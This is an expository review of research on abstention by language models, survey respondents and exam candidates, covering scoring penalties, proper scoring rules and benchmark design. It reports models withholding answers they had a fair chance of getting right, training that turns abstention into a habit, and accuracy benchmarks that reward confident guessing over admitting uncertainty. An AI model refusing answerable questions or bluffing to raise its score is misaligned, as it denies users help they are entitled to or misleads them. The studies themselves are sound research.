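Zong and colleagues included this second round in their experiment, and their results imply that GPT-5 mini was right on 36% of the questions it had declined. Ling and colleagues reran the puzzles on which models had chosen "Unknown", and about 66% of the forced answers were right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, forced answers first. GPT-4o answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. It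 then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a false warning that some might have no correct answer. This time it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. If it was equally accurate both times on the questions it answered in the second round, it had originally got about 60% of the declined questions right (33.7 of 56.6 percentage points).

| Test | Questions declined | Right when forced | Right by blind guessing |
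|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini on PopQA (Zong and colleagues) | 71% | 36% | Low |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on PopQA (Zong and colleagues) | 30% | 31% | Low |
| OLMo 3 7B on trivia, told to abstain if under 50% sure (Moon) | 97% | 32% | Low |
| Three models on true-or-false puzzles (Ling and colleagues) | 35% | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-4o on four-option SimpleQA (Kumaran and colleagues) | 57% | About 60% | 25% |

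On some of these tests, a model can do better than blind guessing without knowing the answer. One of the SimpleQA questions asked who had received an engineering award, and "Golden Gate" was among the options. A model that rules out one or two absurd options and guesses among the rest will be right a third or half of the time. PopQA has no options, but it includes questions such as which sport someone plays, and "football" is a good guess even if the model knows nothing about the person. Even so, the gap is too large for guessing to explain all of it.

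Both models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than on those they declined. GPT-5 mini was right on 78% of the questions it answered and would have been right on 36% of those it declined. But it withheld more than half of the correct answers it could have given. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, which was right on about 69% of the questions it answered and would have been right on about 60% of those it declined. Whether it is worth losing correct answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A doctor, for example, might well prefer no answer to one with a 36% chance of being right.

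Saving effort can't be why the models withheld correct answers here, although satisficing would produce the same result. GPT-4o replied with a single digit whether it answered or abstained. In the logic puzzles, the models wrote out their reasoning before they chose "Unknown". According to a small classifier, this reasoning had reached the correct conclusion in 41% of the cases where the model then abstained, and a wrong one in another 37%. This is weak evidence that the models knew the answers, but they had done the reasoning whether or not their conclusion was correct.

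### How a model settles between answering and abstaining

Graham's idea that survey respondents have a personal cut-off for answering fits models fairly well. Kumaran and colleagues took the probability GPT-4o gave its chosen answer in the first round, adjusted it to match how often the model was right, and used this confidence score to predict abstention in the second round. The score was about ten times as strong a predictor as the question's difficulty or topic. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

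Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B. A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds to a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. They averaged these numbers over questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average for questions on which it was not. While the model worked on new questions, they added this difference to raise its confidence or subtracted it to lower it. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Accuracy among the answers given fell only from 59% to 54%, so the extra answers must have been right about half the time, twice the rate of blind guessing.

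Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that push it one way or the other. Before writing its first word, a model gives every possible word a score. They defined a margin:

Margin = highest score of any word that begins an answer − highest score of any word that begins an abstention

A positive margin favours answering. Across ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin's sign matched what the model did next 97.6% of the time. The margin was lower on average for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

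Because each part of the model adds its output to a running total, the margin is roughly the sum of contributions from hundreds of parts. To find the ones that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each part a setting from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and adjusted all the settings together to separate answerable from unanswerable questions as widely as possible. They then pushed every setting towards on, and afterwards towards off. Parts that stayed on when pushed towards off promote answering, and parts that stayed off when pushed towards on promote abstaining. Together, these made up a median of about 5% of each model's parts.

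The parts that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than the parts that promote abstention. By the time the abstention parts act, the running total already favours an answer, and they often shift it too little to change the outcome. Amplifying either group up to threefold shifted the models' decisions in the expected direction. Extreme amplification of the answering parts nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention parts even a thousandfold did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

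Switching off the answering parts also made models answer more often, apparently because those parts carry much of the information about which questions are answerable. The answering and abstaining parts therefore seem to do more than oppose each other. Besides answering questions they should not have, the models wrongly abstained on 32% of answerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to use the circuit's activity alone to decide when to abstain, wrongful abstentions fell to 13% and overall accuracy rose by 12.2 points. The models had information about which questions they could answer but used it poorly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models, which registered internally that a problem had no solution but did not say so.

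Invented names may cause a separate kind of error. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found circuits for recognising familiar names, and the model hallucinates when these circuits misfire. An invented name that sounds familiar could plausibly make them misfire, much as a single word in the name of a fictitious bill can prompt an opinion.

### Learned habits and human motives

People and models are both sensitive to how a question offers the option to abstain. Strongly worded filters can discourage survey respondents from answering. GPT-4o's warning included the advice that it is "better to be safe than sorry", and could have similarly raised the model's cut-off for answering.

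The causes are probably different in people and models. Nobody has established that models have a counterpart to human fatigue, boredom or embarrassment. Most of the tests above put each question in a fresh conversation, so the model had not already answered a long series of questions. Models might still behave differently after 80 questions in one conversation, but fatigue would not explain the change, because nothing in a model is depleted as it works.

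Training can make models overuse an option to abstain. Ling and colleagues found that overuse of "Unknown" emerges when developers train a text predictor to follow instructions, and that larger models are less prone to it. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to science questions for which it was never correct. A small model chose it 7.1% of the time. After a round of training on preferred and rejected replies, a version of the same model chose it 86.5% of the time, and adding the option lowered that version's accuracy by 49 points. Training can therefore turn abstention into a habit that has little to do with what the model knows. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) produced the same behaviour without further training. Shifting Llama 3.1's internal numbers in one direction made it abstain on 98% of answerable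 questions, compared with 9% when the shift was in a random direction.

A model's rate of abstention is therefore an even poorer guide to its knowledge than a person's. Llama 3.1 70B was given the same warning as GPT-4o and abstained on only 4% of the questions. It may have been more confident, or it may have learned a lower confidence cut-off for answering. The rates alone can't separate these explanations, as with the men and women in The Argument's polls. But researchers can ask a model every declined question again and get an answer, which few survey respondents would agree to.

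## How penalties for wrong answers change what exam candidates do

Exam boards can set a numerical threshold for how sure a candidate should be before answering, through the marks they deduct for a wrong answer. Survey researchers can shift respondents' threshold only roughly, by making "don't know" seem more or less welcome. Candidates do respond to penalties, but many leave more questions blank than the marking rule justifies.

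### The arithmetic of a penalty

When multiple-choice tests became common, critics objected that candidates could earn marks by luck. Examiners responded with formula scoring, which subtracts points for wrong answers so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. The alternative, number-right scoring, counts only correct answers.

Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a guide for exam designers, explains the original reasoning. Examiners assumed that a candidate either knows the answer or picks at random from all the options. On questions with four options, a random picker gets one right for every three wrong. Three wrong answers therefore suggest one lucky right answer, and the examiner takes off one point to cancel it. If each question has k options, and the candidate gets R right and W wrong:

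Score = R − W / (k − 1)

Blank answers neither gain nor lose marks. Suppose a candidate takes a 50-question test with five options per question, answers 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The score is 25 − 12/4 = 22. Under the examiners' assumption, the candidate guessed 15 times, got three of those right by luck, and knew the other 22 correct answers.

A blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so its average value is:

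1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0

The same method works for any other penalty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points. A candidate with probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p)λ points on average by answering. This is better than leaving a blank when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This value is the answer threshold. With the formula-scoring penalty of 1/(k − 1), the threshold is 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess.

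On the old SAT, most questions had five options and candidates lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, so answering raised their expected score if their chance of being right was above 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Candidates who could rule out even one option had at least a 25% chance.

| Options ruled out | Chance that a guess is right | Average gain from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 points |
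| One | 25% | 0.06 points |
| Two | 33% | 0.17 points |
| Three | 50% | 0.38 points |

For years, examiners nevertheless told candidates not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out that this was unfair, because candidates who ignored the instruction would tend to outscore equally able candidates who followed it. Frary reports that nearly all later instructions encouraged candidates to guess whenever they could eliminate an option, and advised only against completely blind guesses.

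The SAT penalty therefore gave a candidate who was merely unsure no reason to leave a question blank. Giving them a reason would have required a much larger penalty. If candidates should answer only when their confidence is above a threshold t, a wrong answer must lose them t/(1 − t) points, which is one point for a threshold of 50% and nine points for a threshold of 90%.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that under formula scoring, a rational candidate who wants the highest average score never does worse by answering than by leaving a blank. They found that even the advice to guess from partial knowledge is problematic, though generally beneficial. One difficulty is that a misinformed candidate who has ruled out the correct option and guesses among the others is certain to lose points, and would have done better to leave the question blank.

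### Blanks that would have been right

Researchers have checked whether candidates follow this arithmetic by having them answer the questions they had left blank, as others did with survey respondents who said "don't know". The results, which Frary summarises, conflict. In 1977 Lawrence Cross and Frary found that candidates beat chance on the questions they had omitted, and that how much they gained was related to their personality. Glenn Rowley and Ross Traub reported in the same year that candidates who believed they knew nothing about a question could still do better than chance on it. But William Angoff and William Schrader, who compared large groups of candidates in 1984, saw no reason to think that omitted answers would have beaten chance. Mark Albanese reanalysed their data two years later and concluded that they would have in one phase of the study. He also raised concerns about their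 use of volunteers. The safest reading is that candidates have no useful knowledge about many of the questions they leave blank, but that some candidates regularly lose points by not answering.

Some candidates avoid guessing because they misunderstand the rule. Surveys have confirmed that many believe random guessing will probably lower their score, although on average it makes no difference. Others object to guessing itself. *Shut Up And Guess*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a student, Larry, who refused on moral grounds to guess on a true-or-false test that took off half a point for each error. Each guess on that test was worth a quarter of a point on average, and someone who guessed 30 times had only about a 2% chance of losing points overall. On a later test with no penalty, Larry guessed quite a few answers. His friend suspected that Larry's moral objection had hidden a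 fear of losing points.

Candidates may also have goals other than a high average score. Someone who needs a much higher mark than their knowledge would earn should guess at every opportunity, because they can pass only by luck. Someone who is already sure of passing has a reason to avoid risking marks on a guess. Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded that it is very hard to write adequate instructions for candidates with such goals.

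### Men, women and the risk of losing points

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2012) provides the most detailed evidence on who leaves questions blank. It reports a laboratory experiment with 406 people at Harvard Business School. Participants first took a test of 20 history questions from SAT practice papers, each with four options, and could skip any question. Some participants lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, and others lost nothing. Even with the penalty, a blind guess gained a sixteenth of a point on average, so participants could maximize their expected score by answering every question.

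Participants then decided whether to accept each of 20 gambles with the same payoffs as the questions but with known odds. Finally, they saw the history questions again, had to answer all of them and reported how sure they were. To give them a reason to report honestly, Baldiga asked how accurate a randomly drawn "robot" would have to be before they would let it answer for them. Anyone who overstated their confidence would sometimes keep their own answer when the robot's was more likely to be right.

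Without a penalty, all but one of the 102 participants answered every question. With the penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women 2.84. Both sexes skipped fewer when Baldiga told them that the questions came from SAT papers, which may have reminded them of the usual advice to guess. Women still skipped more than men, averaging 2.04 questions to men's 1.06.

Women skipped more questions than men who got the same number right in the compulsory round, so differences in knowledge did not explain the gap. Confidence did not explain it either, since men and women who performed alike were about equally sure of their answers. Women were more cautious in the gambles. The riskiest one they accepted had a 43% chance of winning on average, compared with 39% for men. According to the published version (2014), these differences in risk attitudes explain less than half of the gap. Among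 people who were equally sure and equally cautious, women were still about a third more likely to skip a given question.

Participants earned 50 cents a point, so the penalty for a wrong answer was about 12 cents, and fear of losing money seems unlikely to explain the rest of the gender gap. Baldiga suggests that men and women may differ in which hurts their self-image more, giving a wrong answer or skipping a question they could have got right, but the experiment did not test this.

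Skipping questions lowered scores. Women scored nearly half a point (about a tenth of a standard deviation) less than men who had the same number right in the compulsory round. Each skipped question lowered the score by nearly a quarter of a point. Under this rule, an answer with a 40% chance of being right is worth a quarter of a point on average (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25). Participants would therefore have got roughly two in five of the skipped questions right, compared with one in four by blind guessing.

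Exam boards can also discourage guessing by rewarding blanks instead of penalising errors. On a test with five options per question, giving a fifth of a point for each blank ranks any set of completed answer sheets in the same order as formula scoring. But candidates may answer differently under the two rules. Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal show in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* that the same strategy is optimal under both rules only for candidates who are indifferent to risk. Prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices, also predicts a difference, because people tend to gamble more when they think they face a loss. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* reports three experiments with hypothetical tests that support this prediction.

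Iriberri and Rey-Biel studied about 10,000 mathematics tests in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*. They found that women still left more questions blank than men when blanks earned points.

Some evidence from real exams is hard to explain by attitudes to risk. Baldiga cites a 1991 study by Gershon Ben-Shakhar and Yakov Sinai of high school students in Jerusalem, in which girls skipped more questions than boys even when wrong answers carried no penalty and the instructions told everyone to guess. In *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, Saygin and Atwater (2021) analysed Turkey's college admissions test and found that women skipped significantly more than men only in the quantitative track. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk should have made women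 skip more in every subject. Candidates' beliefs about their own ability in a subject explained part of the gap, so confidence probably matters in real exams even though it did not in Baldiga's history test.

### Dropping the penalty

The College Board, which runs the SAT, removed its penalty for wrong answers in March 2016. It said that counting only right answers would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. The SAT's main rival, the ACT, already had no penalty. Giving a best answer to every question had also been sound policy under the old rule, so the change mainly helped candidates who had not understood that rule or were unwilling to take the risk.

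Chile offers better evidence of what such a change does. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) compares exam data from before and after Chile stopped penalising wrong answers in its national college entrance exam. Women had skipped many more questions than men under the penalty, and removing it reduced that gap. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

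Some of this was bound to happen, because candidates gain nothing by leaving a blank when wrong answers carry no penalty. The change in scores is more informative. If women had been skipping only questions on which they would have guessed blindly, a standard formula-scoring penalty would not have lowered their scores on average, and removing it would not have helped them relative to men. The gap in scores narrowed, which suggests that women had been skipping questions they had a fair chance of getting right. Comparing different years cannot rule out other changes in the candidates, but it does show the pattern Baldiga found in the laboratory also appearing in a high-stakes exam.

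Other exams kept a penalty. The economics site VoxEU listed the Turkish and Finnish university entrance exams among those that had used one. Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that the MIR, which Spain uses to select doctors for specialist training, scores wrong answers and blanks differently. The GRE, for admission to US graduate schools, and the USMLE, for US medical licences, score them the same way.

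### Luck against temperament

The case for penalties is that guessing makes scores less accurate. Suppose two candidates each know 30 of the 50 answers on a test with five options per question and guess the other 20. Each will guess four correctly on average, but one could easily get two right and the other six. Number-right scoring would then give them 32 and 36, although they know the same amount.

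Formula scoring, which penalizes wrong answers, makes scores more accurate only if it persuades candidates to leave blanks. Suppose two candidates each know 30 answers on a 50-question exam and guess the other 20, and one guesses 2 correctly while the other guesses 6. Subtracting a quarter point for each wrong answer changes their scores from 32 and 36 to 27.5 and 32.5. When everybody answers all 50 questions, each number-right score R becomes (5R − 50)/4, so the ranking doesn't change. If both candidates leave the 20 questions blank instead, both score 30.

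In 1974 the psychometrician Frederic Lord found a condition under which that gain is real. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, he called the old assumption that candidates either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible" and replaced it with a weaker one. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* explains this weaker assumption: candidates leave blank only the questions on which they would otherwise have guessed completely at random. If it holds, formula scores are more reliable than number-right scores. Someone who leaves a blank despite a 40% chance of being right breaks Lord's condition, and Baldiga's participants seem to have done so often.

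Blanks also hide differences between candidates. A candidate torn between two options and one who had never heard of the subject both leave the same blank. A Paris School of Economics summary of Alexis Direr's work describes this as a second source of error, to be weighed against the error from guessing. Direr calculated that the best marking rule for estimating ability depends on the length of the test. For short tests, that rule gives a blank a positive mark.

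David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel recommended number-right scoring because it discourages blanks and copes with differences in what candidates want and in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) went further in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, calling formula scoring an "irrational" practice that fails to get rid of guessing.

In *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, Espinosa and Gardeazabal used simulations and reached the opposite conclusion. They modelled students who choose the best strategy given their knowledge and attitude to risk, and found that the penalty that made scores most accurate was relatively high. It disadvantaged cautious students, but this effect was small compared with the error from guessing that it prevented. The result held whether students had partial knowledge or simply knew an answer or didn't,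 and also when the exam had a pass mark.

Data from a real exam support the same conclusion. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna used data from the Turkish university entrance exam to estimate candidates' attitudes to risk. Women and high-ability candidates were significantly more risk-averse, but this had little effect on their scores, which the paper treats as an argument for penalties.

These findings are compatible with Baldiga's, since a tenth of a standard deviation is a small effect. The disagreement is about whether a small bias is worse than a larger amount of luck. Lucky guesses don't consistently help the same candidates, and an exam board can reduce their effect by asking more questions. Making an exam four times as long halves their effect relative to the total score. Caution lowers the same people's scores every time, and a longer exam doesn't correct this. The simulations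 may also understate the harm from penalties, because the simulated students leave blanks only when it benefits them. Real candidates also leave blanks because they have misread the rule or underestimate their own knowledge.

Frary's advice on penalties depends on the kind of test. A penalty can be worthwhile when many candidates cannot rule out even one option on many questions, as in a very hard admissions test. It can also help in a test of speed, where candidates would otherwise fill in the last answers at random as time ran out. In an ordinary classroom test, most students know something about most questions, so a penalty changes little. Even where a penalty might help, he thinks examiners should first check whether it improves the scores and how many candidates it harms.

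### Marking that asks for confidence

Both kinds of scoring force an unsure candidate either to give an answer or to withhold it. Confidence-based marking lets the candidate give an answer and report the doubt. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed a version in which students pick an answer and then one of three confidence levels. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies several exam-marking schemes to language models, lists the marks for a right answer as 1, 2 and 3 at the low, middle and high levels, and for a wrong answer as 0, −2 and −6.

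For a student with probability p of being right, the average marks are:

Low: p

Medium: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

High: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

The low and medium levels give the same average mark when p = 4p − 2, so p = 2/3. Medium and high give the same average mark when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, so p = 4/5. A student gets the highest average mark by choosing low confidence when the chance of being correct is below 67%, medium when it is between 67% and 80%, and high when it is above 80%.

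| Chance of being right | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Candidates have no reason to leave a question blank, because a wrong answer at the lowest level loses no marks. The scheme rewards them for knowing which of their answers are shaky. Suppose two students each get 75% of their answers right, which would earn them the same result under number-right scoring. The first cannot tell which answers are more likely to be right, so is 75% sure of each one and does best by choosing medium throughout, for an average of 1 mark per question. The second is 95% sure of half the answers and 55% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates. This student averages 1.55 marks per question by choosing high for the first half and low for the rest.

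An overconfident student who always chooses high but is right only 60% of the time loses an average of 0.6 marks per question. Temperament still has some influence, since a cautious student may choose too low a level, but near the switching points this mistake loses few marks. A student with a 70% chance of being right who chooses low instead of medium gives up a tenth of a mark on average, whereas leaving that question blank on the old SAT would have given up more than six-tenths of a point. The loss can be larger at high confidence. A student who is 95% sure and chooses low gives up an average of 1.6 marks.

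### Scoring a stated probability

A finer scheme asks for a probability instead of a level, but it is hard to mark the replies so that candidates don't gain by exaggerating. Suppose a candidate thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true, and the examiner awards a score equal to the probability the candidate gave to the correct verdict. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but reporting 100% earns 0.7. Under this rule, candidates do best by claiming certainty about anything that seems more likely than not.

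A proper scoring rule is one under which a respondent gets the best average score by reporting exactly what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. It squares the gap between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the respondent's real belief is p, the average score is:

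p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on the candidate's belief, so the candidate cannot change it by reporting a different number. The term before it is zero when q equals p and grows with the gap between them. A candidate who is 70% sure gets an average score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.30 by reporting 100%, and 0.25 by reporting 50%, so overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse. For a question with several options, the examiner adds up the squared gaps across all the options.

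*Check The Scoreboard* traces this approach to exams to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in 1965 about measuring partial knowledge of a test question. Some university courses in decision analysis now use it. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams in which students assign a probability to every option and do best by stating their true beliefs.

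Other proper scoring rules penalize errors differently. Decision Science News lists one in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Someone who gave that answer 25% scores −1.4, someone who gave it 1% scores −4.6, and someone who gave it zero scores negative infinity. The Brier score for a true-or-false question, by contrast, is at worst 1.

A respondent who dislikes risk can still limit their worst possible score by reporting less confidence than they have. If they are 90% sure and report 90%, their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong. Reporting 70% gives 0.09 or 0.49, which is worse on average but avoids the worst outcome. Baldiga's robot method avoids this problem because the report affects only the chance that the submitted answer is right, and everyone prefers a better chance whatever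 their attitude to risk.

Letting test-takers express doubt can change which group scores higher. *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Glenn Harrison and colleagues in which people took an intelligence test for money and could spread their answers across the options according to how sure they were. Women scored higher than men. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy* (2024), a working paper from the same project, argues that women do not lack confidence, but respond to risk as any cautious person should. On this account, a test that accepts only one answer per question scores women's caution as if it were a lack of knowledge.

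## Penalties for wrong answers in tests of language models

A test that gives no credit for abstaining can rank a language model that declines to answer when unsure below one that guesses. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions and scored 16.0%, while o4-mini scored 20.6%. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the questions and instructed both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and scored 21.8%, while o4-mini scored 20.2%.

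Most of the extra answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini attempted another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by less than six points. Assuming it did as well as before on the questions it had already answered, only about 9% of its new answers were right, compared with 43% of its original ones. Declining those extra questions had lost it the lead on accuracy, but a user would have missed few correct answers.

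Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, as some exams do, and to state the penalty to the model. They use the term "open rubric" for a question that states its scoring rule.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Under accuracy scoring, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has this advantage whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, as long as some reply could be correct.

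The proof applies even if the model isn't trying to score well, because a developer who compares two versions by accuracy will tend to keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench, in which models fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for uncertainty. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with made-up facts.

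Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but every answer is still false, and some users will ignore the stated confidence.

### False answers from pretraining alone

Kalai and colleagues make a separate claim about pretraining, which would hold even if every benchmark rewarded abstention. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, recognising them. Suppose a researcher makes a list in which half the entries are true statements like those in the training text and half are random false ones. She sorts the list with a pretrained model, accepting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

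Model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements the model could make, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The 2 appears because false statements fill only half the list. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the list, but the researcher accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model therefore produces each false statement she wrongly accepts at least twice as often as it appears on the list. Calibration accounts for the true statements she wrongly rejects.

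If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can't tell the true date from a false one better than chance. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so a perfectly calibrated model that always gives a date must be wrong about these birthdays at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the text has missed. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be new. The error rate should therefore be roughly at least as high as the share of facts that appear once.

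Teaching a model to abstain during post-training can break the calibration that this bound relies on. Rare facts also don't explain every error. Models have often invented references, even though publications usually appear in many places, including web pages, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. Models have also miscounted the letters in a word because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

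### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Adding L to all three scores gives 1 + L, L and 0. Dividing each by 1 + L gives 1, L/(1 + L) and 0. Neither step changes which reply has the best average score, so a penalty of L is equivalent to a reward for abstaining of:

t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 3 points corresponds to a reward t of 3/4 of a point for abstaining. A model offered that reward should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, so t is also the threshold for answering.

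Research on exams showed that people don't always treat equivalent scoring rules alike. Kalai and colleagues mostly rewarded abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers, because they thought that version was easier to understand. They got similar results in a small check with penalties.

Some researchers want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, because no single penalty suits every use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a model may lose points because it answers at a different level of confidence from the one the examiner had in mind.

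### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

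Each cell in the table shows a model's average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, 1-point penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
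| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns of scores together show how often the model was wrong, which accuracy alone does not. GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and scored 0.05 with a 1-point penalty, so it got about 44% wrong. With the check, it got 42% right and about 14% wrong. The check prevented roughly two-thirds of the errors, but an accuracy leaderboard would show only a seven-point drop.

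All four models gained from the check under a 1-point penalty they hadn't been told about, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the rule raised the unaided models' scores under the penalty, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, because they could adjust to it.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that with a stated rule, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. The check used at zero penalty was different, though. Its instructions told the models never to abstain, so a model that had produced two answers picked the better one instead of declining. That result shows that a second attempt can improve a guess, but it isn't evidence about abstention.

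With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. To break even at 3 points, a model needs to be right on at least 75% of the questions it answers. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four, had been right on only about 72% without a stated rule. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more with each increase in the stated threshold in all cases but one, although not by enough.

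A negative score alone is not enough to tell whether the model misjudged its chance of being right, or judged it well but failed to compare it with the threshold.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon tried to separate these possibilities in November 2026, using Kalai and colleagues' wording on models small enough to study closely. Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three successive stages of post-training, for 12 versions in all. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that named "I abstain" as a reply raised the versions' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

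That increase alone does not show that the models had begun to follow the rule. A model that follows it should abstain more when the threshold rises, or at least no less. With the added line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

| Model | Rule only, 50% threshold | Rule only, 90% threshold | With "I abstain" line, 50% threshold | With "I abstain" line, 90% threshold |
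|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of all 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

The flat rates alone don't show whether a model is following the rule. A model whose confidence was below 50% on nearly every question could follow the rule and still decline nearly every question at both thresholds. OLMo 3 might look like such a model, since it would have been right on only 32% of the questions it declined at the 50% threshold.

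The results without the added line are harder to excuse, because raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 5.5 points when it should have raised it. Moon also compared decisions on the same question across five thresholds. Anyone who declines a bet should also decline it at worse odds, but the models sometimes declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one. This happened on between 1% and 40% of the questions, depending on the version. These reversals are consistent with the rule only if stating a different threshold changed the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

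Moon then showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct so the model didn't have to judge this itself, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, a model following the rule would answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. The average score for making this switch was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

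When Moon posed the same choice without showing a question or answer, the average rose to 0.18. Having its own answer in view may make a model use the number less. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the probability Moon supplied, so for these two models the test doesn't fully isolate the comparison with the threshold. OLMo 3's choices depended mostly on the supplied probability and still barely changed with the threshold.

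The models responded much more to wording. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted abstention without mentioning any threshold produced 55%. Similarly, telling the larger models in Kim and Jung's study that every option might be wrong changed their behaviour far more than quadrupling the penalty did.

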